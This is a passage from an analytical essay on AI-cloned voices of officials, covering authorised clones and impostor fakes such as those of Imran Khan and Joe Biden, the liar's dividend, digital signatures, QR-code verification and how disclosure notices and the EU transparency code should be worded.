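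But people want to know more than how a message reads. Participants misjudged the authenticity of the debate answers, and they could not have discovered from the text which ones the politicians had actually given. An employee also learns something from a dismissal letter about how much care the director took, and knowing that ChatGPT drafted it is relevant to that. In the attack advertisements, the notice changed people's opinion of the candidate responsible but not of the target, which is roughly how a sensible person would use that information.

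Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the loss. People gain nothing by remembering less of a health message because AI wrote it, or by concluding that there is no job fair because the voice announcing it is AI-generated. An office has good reason to prevent these mistakes, for example by giving a number people can call to check. Doubts about the translation are more reasonable if nobody has reviewed it, and the office can answer them by having someone review it.

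The rest of the lost trust was based on a false belief about the mayor's Mandarin or his effort. Losing it may be painful for a mayor who meant well, but he is not entitled to keep it.

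## How the public can tell an authorised voice from a fake

A scammer can truthfully label a voice as AI-generated, just as a city can. People therefore need to know both whether AI generated an official's voice and whether the message came from the official's office.

| | The office sent it | Somebody else sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Software generated the voice | Adams's call in Mandarin | The fake call in President Biden's voice |
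| A person spoke the words | Mamdani's video in Mandarin | A prank call by a human impressionist |

Listeners can learn from a label only whether a voice is AI-generated. Someone deciding whether to travel to a hiring hall or stay home on election day mostly needs to know whether the official authorised the message.

### Impostors

Fakes of officials are now common. In October 2026, Nithya Raman's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles filed ethics complaints against a political spending group over an AI voice that impersonated her, according to Seedorff (2026), in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*. In December, Karen Bass denounced a clip as an AI-generated fake of her voice a day after it surfaced on VeniceIntel, a social media page about local crime, according to *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online*. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says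 Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reports that she urged people to "verify the source and authenticity" of information before sharing it. That is good advice, but it is hard to follow when all a listener has is a 23-second clip.

In August, pro-Kremlin channels on Telegram spread videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports that the videos received about 130,000 views in two weeks.

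Impostors also approach people privately. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable. A minister who gets a private voicemail that sounds like Rubio can't verify it by checking whether the same message was released publicly. The safest check is to call Rubio's office on a number the ministry already has.

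### Imran Khan's authorised clone and the fake

Voters in Pakistan's 2024 election encountered both an authorised voice clone and a fake of the same politician, Imran Khan. Khan, a former prime minister, had been in jail since August 2023, and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies. It held one online on the night of 17 December 2023. According to DW, Khan sent notes through his lawyers, who expanded them into a script. Software from ElevenLabs then read the script in a clone of his voice. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) reports that the four-minute speech came at the end of a five-hour live stream, which drew more than 4.5 million views despite internet disruptions.

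The party disclosed the clone by captioning the speech at intervals with "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". Jibran Ilyas, who ran the project, explained in The Nation's *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?* that he wanted to give the audience "the feeling that Imran Khan was there", but with a disclaimer. Azhar Mashwani, an aide to Khan, said that the speech began and ended with Khan's real voice. He put the clone's likeness at 60 to 65% and said it "made people believe that Mr Khan actually delivered the speech", according to Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023). Any viewers who did believe this must have missed or ignored the caption. A business manager in Lahore, however, found the voice unconvincing and the grammar strange.

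On 7 February 2024, the day before the vote, another recording in Khan's voice spread on X. The voice addressed "my fellow Pakistanis", as it had in the December speech, complained about the arrest of party workers and said that PTI would boycott the election, which gave supporters who believed it no reason to vote. One post had 172,200 views, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site.

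PTI called the recording fake on its verified X account. In a video posted on Khan's own account, he said that the elections were tomorrow and asked people to vote. Gandhi (2024) found in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* that he had filmed the video before his arrest, as its caption stated. The party thus countered the fake with Khan's real voice, but a recording at least six months old couldn't show what he had decided that week.

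When fact-checkers tried to establish whether AI had made the boycott message, Gandhi's detection tool gave a probability of only 59%. The experts consulted for Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls* (2024) were much more certain. Tanmay Srivastava, a specialist in audio forensics, noticed a flat intonation, mechanical "s" and "t" sounds, and noise apparently added afterwards to make the clip seem genuine. Researchers at an Indian university ran four detection models. Two gave confidence scores above 0.9, and a third gave the maximum of 1.

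Even a perfect detector of AI voices couldn't have shown that the boycott call was fake, because Khan's authorised speeches were synthetic too. His verified account had released AI voice messages throughout the campaign, as Gandhi notes. The useful evidence was where each message had appeared and what the party said about it. Soch Fact Check couldn't test the audio independently, but it reached the right conclusion by relying mainly on PTI's denial.

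Candidates aligned with PTI won the most seats, and the party used the clone to declare victory in another labelled video, according to The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024). The fake evidently didn't keep most of Khan's supporters at home, but we can't tell from the result how many it did. The denial also depended on the party keeping control of accounts that people knew. If the authorities had seized those accounts, supporters would have found it much harder to tell the party's labelled clone from anyone else's.

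### Whether authorised clones make fakes more believable

Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales who writes about AI, accepted that Khan's speeches served a good end but told The New York Times that they were also "undermining our belief in the things we see and hear". The worry applies even to labelled clones, because each one gets people used to synthetic officials and makes the next fake seem less strange. Authorised clones can also remove a warning sign. A call in Mandarin from a mayor who doesn't speak the language ought to seem suspicious, but it won't in a city whose government really sends such calls.

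Any new speech in Khan's voice should have made listeners suspicious, because the prison didn't let people photograph him, let alone record him. But by February his own party had taught supporters to expect new speeches in a slightly robotic version of his voice, and the forged speech sounded the same way.

This is plausible, but it is only one case, and someone might well have faked Khan's voice anyway, because forgers need only public recordings. The warning sign also helps only listeners who recognise it, and the New Yorkers who told Adams they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin evidently didn't.

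People often can't hear that a voice is synthetic, which makes authorised clones more harmful than they would otherwise be. Barrington's listeners missed about four in ten clones and took about a third of the real voices for AI. If half of all voices were synthetic, a voice that such a listener judged to be real would be real about 63% of the time. Listeners did better with long clips and unscripted speech, but official announcements are usually short and scripted. Barrington suggests asking open-ended questions to expose a fake caller, but this doesn't work with a recording. The participants were also listening closely for AI, so someone who answers the phone while distracted will probably do worse.

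Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) removed breaths and clicks from the recordings they used in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for Walsh's worry. Listeners who heard real recordings mixed with good clones labelled 62% of the real ones as human. Another group of 50 heard the same recordings mixed with less convincing AI voices that imitated nobody, and labelled 81% of the real ones as human. Convincing clones seem to have made people doubt genuine speech. But Lavan and colleagues had told everyone to expect AI, and people judged the voices within a single session. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a mayor's labelled clone makes residents more likely to believe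 a fake, or doubt a real recording, months later.

### Denying a genuine recording

Because people know that fakes exist, an official with something to hide can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The advantage a speaker gains this way is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians from either a written report or a video. Some then read a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation or the video was a deepfake. One version of the claim played on general uncertainty about what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

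Among people who had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. Both worked better than apologising or saying nothing. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, the share of people who thought the politician had made the offensive remark fell from 44% to about 35%. The lies mostly failed when the scandal was on video, and they did not reduce people's trust in the media. A fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

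Schiff and colleagues tested text and video but not audio alone, so it is unclear how well the same lie would work against a voice recording. They also collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before cheap voice cloning was widely known. In one of the 2022 experiments, blaming opponents did work against video. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. Greater awareness may have made the lie more believable, but that experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to side with their own party.

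In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him in conversation was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91% distrusted it. Many people argued that AI couldn't yet imitate several people talking over each other and sharing inside jokes. That argument is weaker now, so the same denial might convince more people.

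Mohamed also studied replies to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief. About 82% distrusted the post, but only about 10% of their reasons involved AI. The most common reason was distrust of the person who posted it. Popular replies on X don't represent the public as a poll would, but they suggest that people judge a recording more by its source and their own politics than by how it sounds.

An official whose office uses authorised clones has extra excuses. A mayor caught on a genuine recording can point out that his own staff produce convincing copies of his voice. If an authorised message causes outrage, he can claim he never approved it. The party behind Manoj Tiwari's Haryanvi video similarly changed its story after VICE reported on it. There is no good estimate of how much an office's past use of clones adds to the liar's dividend.

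### How a digital signature works

Since neither listeners nor detectors can establish who sent a message, an office needs a proof that doesn't depend on the sound of the voice. The standard one is a digital signature. New York could have signed its Mandarin recording as follows:

1. **Hashing.** Software turns the audio file into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The slightest change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
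2. **Signing.** The city combines the hash with its private key, a secret number that only the city holds. The result is the signature, which the city publishes with the file.
3. **Checking.** Anyone can get the city's public key, which is mathematically linked to the private one. The listener's software hashes the file it received, then uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

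A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature system, shows the arithmetic. The city publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose the file's hash is 4. The city raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A listener's software raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger changes the address in the recording and the hash becomes 5, the check fails. To sign the new version, the forger would need the secret 7. Anyone can work out the 7 by factoring 33, but real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

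A valid signature proves that somebody with the city's private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the mayor approved the words, that the translation is right or that the job fair exists. It doesn't show whether a person or software produced the voice, because a city can sign either kind of recording. A scammer could replay last year's signed message unless the recording gives a date. The check fails if a thief has copied the private key, or if the listener's software has the wrong public key.

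The proof also gets lost on an ordinary phone call. The network compresses the sound, so the listener's phone receives different data from the file the city signed, and the hashes won't match. The call has no channel to carry the signature either, and the phone has no software to check it.

Online, an office can use Content Credentials, a standard developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A credential combines a signature with a record of how the file was made and edited. If the office records that software generated the voice, listeners can use the credential to check both that the office signed the file and that the voice is AI-generated. But platforms and messaging apps often strip out this information when people upload or forward a file, so a missing credential is weak evidence of a fake at present.

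### What signing does to unsigned recordings

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a missing signature will mean more once most genuine recordings have one. It treats the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance that an unsigned recording is fake even though a detector has passed it. In simplified form:

Chance of a fake = (1 − *s*)*F* ÷ [(1 − *s*)*F* + (1 − *f*)*G*]

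Here *F* is the number of fakes, *G* is the number of genuine unsigned recordings, *s* is the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* is the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 fake and 90 genuine recordings are in circulation, and that the detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings. If none of the recordings are signed, 2 fakes and 81 genuine recordings pass the detector. As far as the public can tell, a politician who calls one of these 83 recordings fake has about a 2% chance of being right. If 80 of the genuine recordings are signed, only 2 fakes and 9 genuine recordings pass the detector unsigned, and the chance for one of those 11 rises to 18%.

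*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the growing doubt about unsigned messages as a penalty for not signing. That penalty is fair for a city that could have signed its announcements. But a politician will never sign a secret recording of himself taking a bribe, so people will doubt the whistleblower who leaks it. A recording app could sign the file for the whistleblower, but this would help only if people trusted the app. Signatures could therefore make official messages more credible and leaked ones easier to deny.

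### Checks that work on the phone

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to verify callers' numbers. The company that starts a call digitally signs a statement about whether the caller has the right to use the number displayed, and the receiving company checks the signature. The system doesn't verify the voice or the message, and older parts of the network don't support it.

It also depends on the first company being careful. Political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the fake Biden call. An estimated tens of thousands of voters received it, and the man who made the audio with ElevenLabs' software earned $150, as Barrington recounts. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, gave them the highest level of verification even though they displayed an uninvolved person's number. The company was later fined $1 million.

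A well-designed watermark can survive the compression on a phone call, but it normally shows only that software made the voice. If a city and a forger used the same program, their audio could carry the same watermark, unless the vendor also encoded which customer had made it. A voice without a watermark may still be synthetic. EU law now requires providers to mark their output, but, as Barrington points out, scammers can switch to software that doesn't add a watermark.

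Ukraine's foreign ministry uses a simpler method, QR codes, to authenticate videos of Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson it introduced in 2024 to read consular statements. Human staff write her messages, according to Inquirer's *Ukraine’s AI chatbot speaks for its foreign ministry*. Each genuine video contains a code that leads to the statement's text on the ministry's website. The ministry doesn't consider a video authentic if it has no code or the code leads to another site, Odessa Journal reports.

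To detect a fake, viewers have to compare what the spokesperson says with the statement on the website and check that the web address really is the ministry's. The code alone isn't proof, since anyone can paste a genuine one into a fake video. Many viewers won't bother with these checks, but a journalist can do them in a minute, and a forger would have to break into the ministry's website to defeat them.

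A city could adapt this for phone calls by publishing each recording in a public archive before dialling, with the date, the original script and the translation. A resident who doubted a call could look it up or ring the city's information line, using a number they already knew and not one given in the call. The archive and the information line would both have to work in the language of the message, because a resident who speaks only Mandarin couldn't use them in English.

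The archive would also have to be complete, since otherwise a message missing from it could be either a fake or a real one left out by mistake. The archive would make it harder for officials to disown their messages and let outsiders catch errors like those in New York's Yiddish call.

### Who may clone an official's voice

Companies that sell voice cloning can stop some fakes before anyone hears them. ElevenLabs blocks clones of public officials and candidates, a policy that began in early 2024 with a list of "no-go voices" for the American and British elections. It has also released a tool that checks whether its own software generated a clip. Neither measure does much against a forger who uses another company's software or a model that anyone can download.

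Officials who want to clone their own voices need an exception to the block. A mayor's consent, for example, is necessary but doesn't show that a message is city business. A request from a city employee shows that the office wants the clone, but not that the mayor has agreed. A careful company would ask for both, confirm the request through the city's published contact details and limit which employees could use the voice.

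Khan would have had trouble meeting those conditions. He held no office, and he could hardly have recorded a sentence from prison to prove his consent. If the rules had required government approval, the government that held him could have blocked his clone. Yet a company that accepts the word of a prisoner's lawyers could be fooled by impostors. Fortune (2024) reports that ElevenLabs' technology produced his speeches, including the victory speech, so the company's safeguards at the time either allowed this or failed to prevent it.

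These decisions give a private company considerable power over elections, particularly in countries it knows little about. An election commission could make them for candidates, but only if it is independent of the government. Whoever decides, the company should publish its conditions and a list of the politicians whose voices it has agreed to clone. Fact-checkers would then know whose synthetic messages might be authorised, and voters could see whether challengers get the same treatment as incumbents.

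## What an adequate disclosure says, and when

A city that discloses its use of a cloned voice has to decide what the notice says, when listeners hear it, and in which language and whose voice. It also has to give listeners a way to check the message or reply to it. A poor notice can mention AI and satisfy the law but still leave people believing that the mayor speaks Mandarin.

### Choosing the facts

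The office could disclose that AI generated the voice, that AI translated the words, that a person checked the translation, and that the official approved the message. A short call rarely has time for all four, so the office should start with whatever its listeners are most likely to get wrong. Telling them that the mayor approved the message adds little, because people already assume this when they hear the mayor's voice, and the office shouldn't send a call the mayor hasn't approved.

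They probably also assume from the fluent speech that someone who knows Mandarin chose or checked the words. If nobody did, the notice should say so too.

A listener who is told "AI generated this voice" could still conclude that the mayor speaks Mandarin but was too busy to record the message. Saying "The mayor doesn't speak Mandarin" prevents that mistake.

The term a disclosure uses for the technology also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which people correctly linked the label "AI generated" to AI content but thought "deepfake" and "manipulated" meant that someone intended to mislead them. A European town that used the AI Act's term, "deepfake", in its disclosure would therefore seem to be saying that it intended to mislead people.

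Giving a reason may make the notice more welcome. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment on AI-generated news images in which people responded better when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave only a disclaimer. Adding "so that you can hear this in Mandarin" might likewise be received better than a bare label, though the experiment used images and the extra words take time.

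### Three notices for a 30-second call

At 150 words a minute, a 30-second call holds 75 words. A 12-word notice takes about five seconds, or 16% of the call. The notices below are in English, but the city would deliver them in Mandarin.

| Notice | Length | False beliefs it removes | False beliefs it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimal:** "The mayor doesn't speak Mandarin. AI made this copy of his voice." | 12 words, 5 seconds, 16% of the call | The mayor speaks Mandarin; he said these words aloud | A person translated or checked the message |
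| **Fuller:** "The mayor approved this message but doesn't speak Mandarin. AI translated it and copied his voice, and a city translator checked the recording. To confirm it, call 311." | 30 words, 12 seconds, 40% of the call | The same two, and that a person translated the message | The mayor wrote the original |
| **Misleading:** "The mayor's office used AI to help translate this message into Mandarin." | 12 words, 5 seconds, 16% of the call | A person translated the message unaided | The mayor speaks Mandarin; he said these words aloud |

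The misleading notice is exactly as long as the minimal one, so an office can't blame the time limit for choosing it. The notice is an example of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A listener who hears that AI helped with the translation can easily assume that the mayor read the translation aloud, and may trust the voice more because the city seems to have been open about using AI.

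Listeners depend on the wording of a disclosure because they can't check by ear whether it is true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports an experiment in which 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces under labels that were sometimes false. Their brain responses followed the label rather than the true source. The experiment tested faces, not voices, but a wrong notice on a phone call would be at least as hard to detect.

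The fuller notice is the most informative but takes up too much of the call. The call must also identify the city and give a phone number, which takes perhaps another 15 words. That leaves about 48 words after the minimal notice, enough to give the date, time and address twice, but only about 30 after the fuller one. Repeating the address is worth more than most of the extra detail, since people in Long's experiment remembered less of a health message when they learned at the start that AI had written it. The city could open with the minimal notice and end with the translator's check and the number for 311, New York's information line.

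These timings are for English. China's labelling standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, gives the normal speaking rate in Chinese as about 120 to 160 characters a minute. At that rate, which is slower than most people talk, a 20-character notice would take 7.5 to 10 seconds, up to a third of the call. An office should time its notice in the language it will use.

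### Language, speaker and timing

An English notice on a Mandarin call is a poor way to inform the people the call is for. The city translated the message because it expected them to struggle with English, so the listeners who understand the notice are mostly those who least needed the translation. An English opening can also make Mandarin speakers hang up before the Mandarin begins.

The notice is clearest in a voice that isn't the mayor's. If the clone announces that it is AI-generated, people still hear only one voice, whereas a second voice gives them the same clue an interpreter's does. A Mandarin-speaking employee could record the 12 words once, and the city could play them before every later call. People would then understand the notice even if the clone were as garbled as New York's Yiddish call. However, people would remember a clone that said "I don't speak Mandarin" in fluent Mandarin,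 which is an argument for having the clone give the notice.

A notice at the start of a call reaches people before they form a false impression, including those who hang up early. In Long's experiment, people who learned about the AI only afterwards trusted the source substantially less. But a voicemail system may cut off the first few seconds of a recorded call, so a short reminder at the end is a useful backup.

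Any phone number in the notice must lead to someone who speaks the listener's language.

### What the EU's code requires for audio

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, gives the most detailed official instructions on these choices. Independent experts wrote it to help companies and public bodies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, which very probably covers a mayor's authorised clone. Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no legal duties, according to the Commission's page on the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). The very few public bodies among them included Barcelona's provincial council and Harghita County Council in Romania.

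For audio without a screen, the code sets these rules:

- **Start:** The deepfake itself must begin with a short spoken disclaimer, in plain and simple language, that discloses its artificial origin.
- **Detail:** Where appropriate, the disclaimer should add whether AI generated the audio or manipulated it. The code also encourages signatories to say what the AI changed.
- **Repetition:** Long recordings and live broadcasts should carry reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements.
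- **Audience:** Signatories must consider listeners' age, language proficiency and familiarity with AI.

If listeners have a screen, for example on a smartphone or in a car, the signatory must add a visual label to the spoken one. A town that sends its message as a voice note could put the label in the accompanying text.

The code doesn't define "regular intervals". According to BCLP's *The AI Office has published its first code of practice* (2026), an earlier draft required one disclaimer for audio shorter than 30 seconds and repeated disclaimers for anything longer. A call of exactly 30 seconds would have just missed the single-disclaimer rule. The final version relies on judgement, and one notice is surely enough for a call that short.

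The weakest provision allows the disclaimer to be "either in the same language as the content or in English". An Austrian town could phone a Turkish speaker in Turkish and give the notice in English, even if neither the town nor the resident uses English. An English notice makes some sense for a clip that could reach anyone online, but not for a call to people chosen because they speak Turkish. A town that relied on the English option would also have trouble explaining how it had met its duty to consider listeners' language proficiency.

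The code's label is also limited in purpose. According to the code's introduction, it tells people that content is artificial in origin, not whether they can trust it. "This audio is AI-generated" may therefore satisfy the code even if nobody has checked the translation and the listener still thinks the mayor knows Turkish. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that what counts as an appropriate disclosure in a given context remains unsettled. A town that wants to correct its listeners' mistaken beliefs will have to disclose more than the code calls for.

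### Sounds instead of sentences

The code lets signatories replace the spoken disclaimer with another audible signal, such as an earcon (a short sound with a fixed meaning). Signatories that do this must teach the public what the signal means, through an information campaign or other means. A sound takes about a second and needs no translation, which makes it attractive to a city that sends calls in thirty languages. But someone must first explain its meaning in all thirty languages, and people on the phone could mistake it for a voicemail beep.

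Everyone would also have to use the same sound. China prescribes a single rhythm, the Morse code for "AI", so people there could in principle learn it once. The EU plans a common sound but doesn't have one yet, so for now neighbouring towns could use different signals.

Another option is to change the voice itself. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, propose that all talking AI systems use a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady low tone. With a tone of 30 hertz (vibrations per second), a frequency of 1,000 hertz in the voice is replaced by two, at 970 and 1,030 hertz. The frequencies in a vowel are normally multiples of its pitch, but the new ones aren't, so the voice sounds metallic.

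Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz with an amplitude of at least 20%. Unlike a spoken notice, the effect runs through the whole recording, so it remains when someone cuts a short clip from a speech. It should also survive an ordinary phone call, which carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Schneier and Raghavan made their examples with a 50-line program that an AI model wrote.

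Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers won't cooperate, and expect the benefit to come from the large companies that supply most synthetic voices. One reader who commented on their essay found the robotic voices grating. The essay's claim that the effect doesn't make speech harder to understand needs testing in Mandarin, which uses pitch to distinguish words. Schneier and Raghavan also call the sound "universally" robotic, which is doubtful for people who didn't grow up with Western science fiction.

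Some people want synthetic voices to be recognisable. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) played 26 English speakers two clones each of their own voice, one from ElevenLabs and one from Speechify. On quality and accuracy, 66.67% of responses preferred the ElevenLabs clone. Yet 52% favoured a robotic clone because people could tell it from a human. Eight participants said their ElevenLabs clone was indistinguishable from their own recording.

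The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. Participants were also judging copies of themselves, so they may have thought about impostors more than someone getting a call about a job fair would. Still, the answers suggest that about half would give up some realism to avoid confusion.

Cloning Adams's voice was meant to make the call sound like him, but a ring modulator, which makes a voice sound robotic, would remove much of the likeness. A city willing to accept that might as well use a stock voice.

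### The official's own introduction, then a stock voice

A city can use the mayor's real voice in a Mandarin message without cloning it. Adams could record one sentence in English, such as "This is Mayor Adams, with a message from the city", and a stock voice could then read the message in Mandarin. Listeners would hear the mayor speak English and then another voice take over, much as they do with an interpreter. The city could use the same introduction for every language, and Adams would have said every word that people heard in his voice.

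To keep people from hanging up during the English, the stock voice could open with "A message in Mandarin from Mayor Adams," followed by the mayor's sentence in English and then the announcement. The two opening sentences take about seven seconds, two more than the minimal notice, and don't leave listeners thinking the mayor speaks Mandarin. Listeners aren't told that the Mandarin voice is software, but that matters less because nobody judges a stock voice's commitment to their community. If AI translated the message and nobody checked it, listeners still have to be told.

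Stock voices need checking as well. Michel and colleagues asked listeners to identify the accents of ElevenLabs' English stock voices. Only 12% thought the voices labelled Indian sounded Indian, and nobody thought those labelled Australian sounded Australian. A voice sold as Haitian Creole may likewise not sound authentic to Haitian listeners.

### Five situations

The right disclosure depends on how much time listeners have, what they might do because of the message, and what the official gains by using an AI-generated voice.

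| Situation | Voice | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alert | Employee, or an obviously synthetic stock voice | After the warning: that a computer translated it, and where to check |
| Routine service notice | Employee, or a clone with a notice | Minimal notice at the start, number to call at the end |
| Policy speech | Interpreter, or a labelled AI dub | Notice at the start and after breaks, with links to the original and the translation |
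| Campaign appeal | Narrator, or a clone with a notice | At the start: that the candidate doesn't speak the language |
| Legislator's restored voice | The legislator's clone | One introduction in the legislator's own words, and a caption on clips |

When officials issue a flood alert, five seconds matter, and people need to believe the warning. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the effect its title describes, and *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which people became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Someone who hears "AI" before "leave your home" may take the warning for a hoax. But a bad translation or a forged evacuation order could do great harm, so listeners need a way to check the message.

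An obviously synthetic voice solves most of this because people can immediately hear that it is a machine. NOAA Weather Radio, the US government's weather broadcast service, has long used such voices, and *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites a 2020 study of their emotional impact. The alert can give the warning first and then repeat the street names in English, so that a bad translation doesn't hide them. A European mayor who used a cloned voice instead probably could not give the warning first, because Article 50 requires the notice no later than first exposure and makes no exception for emergencies.

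The objection that people stop hearing labels is strongest for routine service notices. A resident who gets three calls a month will soon ignore the label as much as they ignore "this call may be recorded". *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* concludes that disclosure policies may have little or no effect on how people use the content.

But the notice only has to stop people believing something false about the mayor, whether or not it changes what they do about the job fair. Nearly everyone who saw the label in that experiment believed the label. A resident who learned about the voice from the first notice loses nothing by ignoring the tenth. The people at risk of being misled are new residents and anyone who had learned to ignore AI notices before hearing this one. A specific sentence about the mayor's Mandarin is harder to ignore than a standard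 phrase about AI.

People who come to rely on labels may also trust unlabelled content too readily. The study cited in *Unspectacular Feed* found that labels on AI images made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. A city that labels its clones should therefore avoid suggesting that every unlabelled call is genuine. It can also reduce the number of notices it needs by using recordings of employees instead of clones.

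**Policy speeches.** A mayor's speech on rent contains promises and opinions, and people judge the mayor by the tone as well as the content. This is a good reason to also tell them what language the mayor spoke, who checked the translation, and where to find the original. A speech leaves more time for disclosure than a phone call does. In a 20-minute radio speech, a five-second notice at the start and again after five, ten and fifteen minutes takes 20 seconds in total, or about 1.7% of the speech.

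The argument for less disclosure is that interruptions spoil a speech and can make a careful translation seem dubious. A broadcaster can put reminders at natural breaks, and a video can carry a small label on screen throughout. The label also protects the mayor when someone posts a 15-second clip of the dub without the introduction.

In campaign appeals, native-sounding Spanish can win a candidate support, so a campaign that doesn't disclose that the voice is AI-generated may gain votes from people who wrongly believe the candidate speaks Spanish. No other situation gives the speaker so much to gain from the listener's mistake. The notice should say that the candidate doesn't speak Spanish, because a bare "AI-generated" label is too weak here.

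Campaigns can fairly reply that a label puts honest candidates at a disadvantage when their rivals don't disclose. This problem calls for a rule that binds every candidate. If the penalty for labeling is large enough, some campaigns may also stop addressing Spanish speakers, who would then know less about their choices. That risk is less serious than it looks, because a narrator can present the same policies in Spanish.

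Disclosure has the least to correct when a legislator uses a clone to restore her own voice. A notice before each of Jane Campbell's remarks would keep drawing attention to her disability. Distorting her voice with a ring modulator would be worse, because it would remove the likeness the clone was meant to restore.

Some disclosure is still useful. A person who comes across a clip online hasn't heard her introduction and may wonder whether the recording is fake, so a caption helps both the viewer and the speaker. More disclosure would be necessary if the software began to compose as well as speak, for example by expanding a few typed words into a paragraph, because other members would then have reason to ask which sentences were hers.
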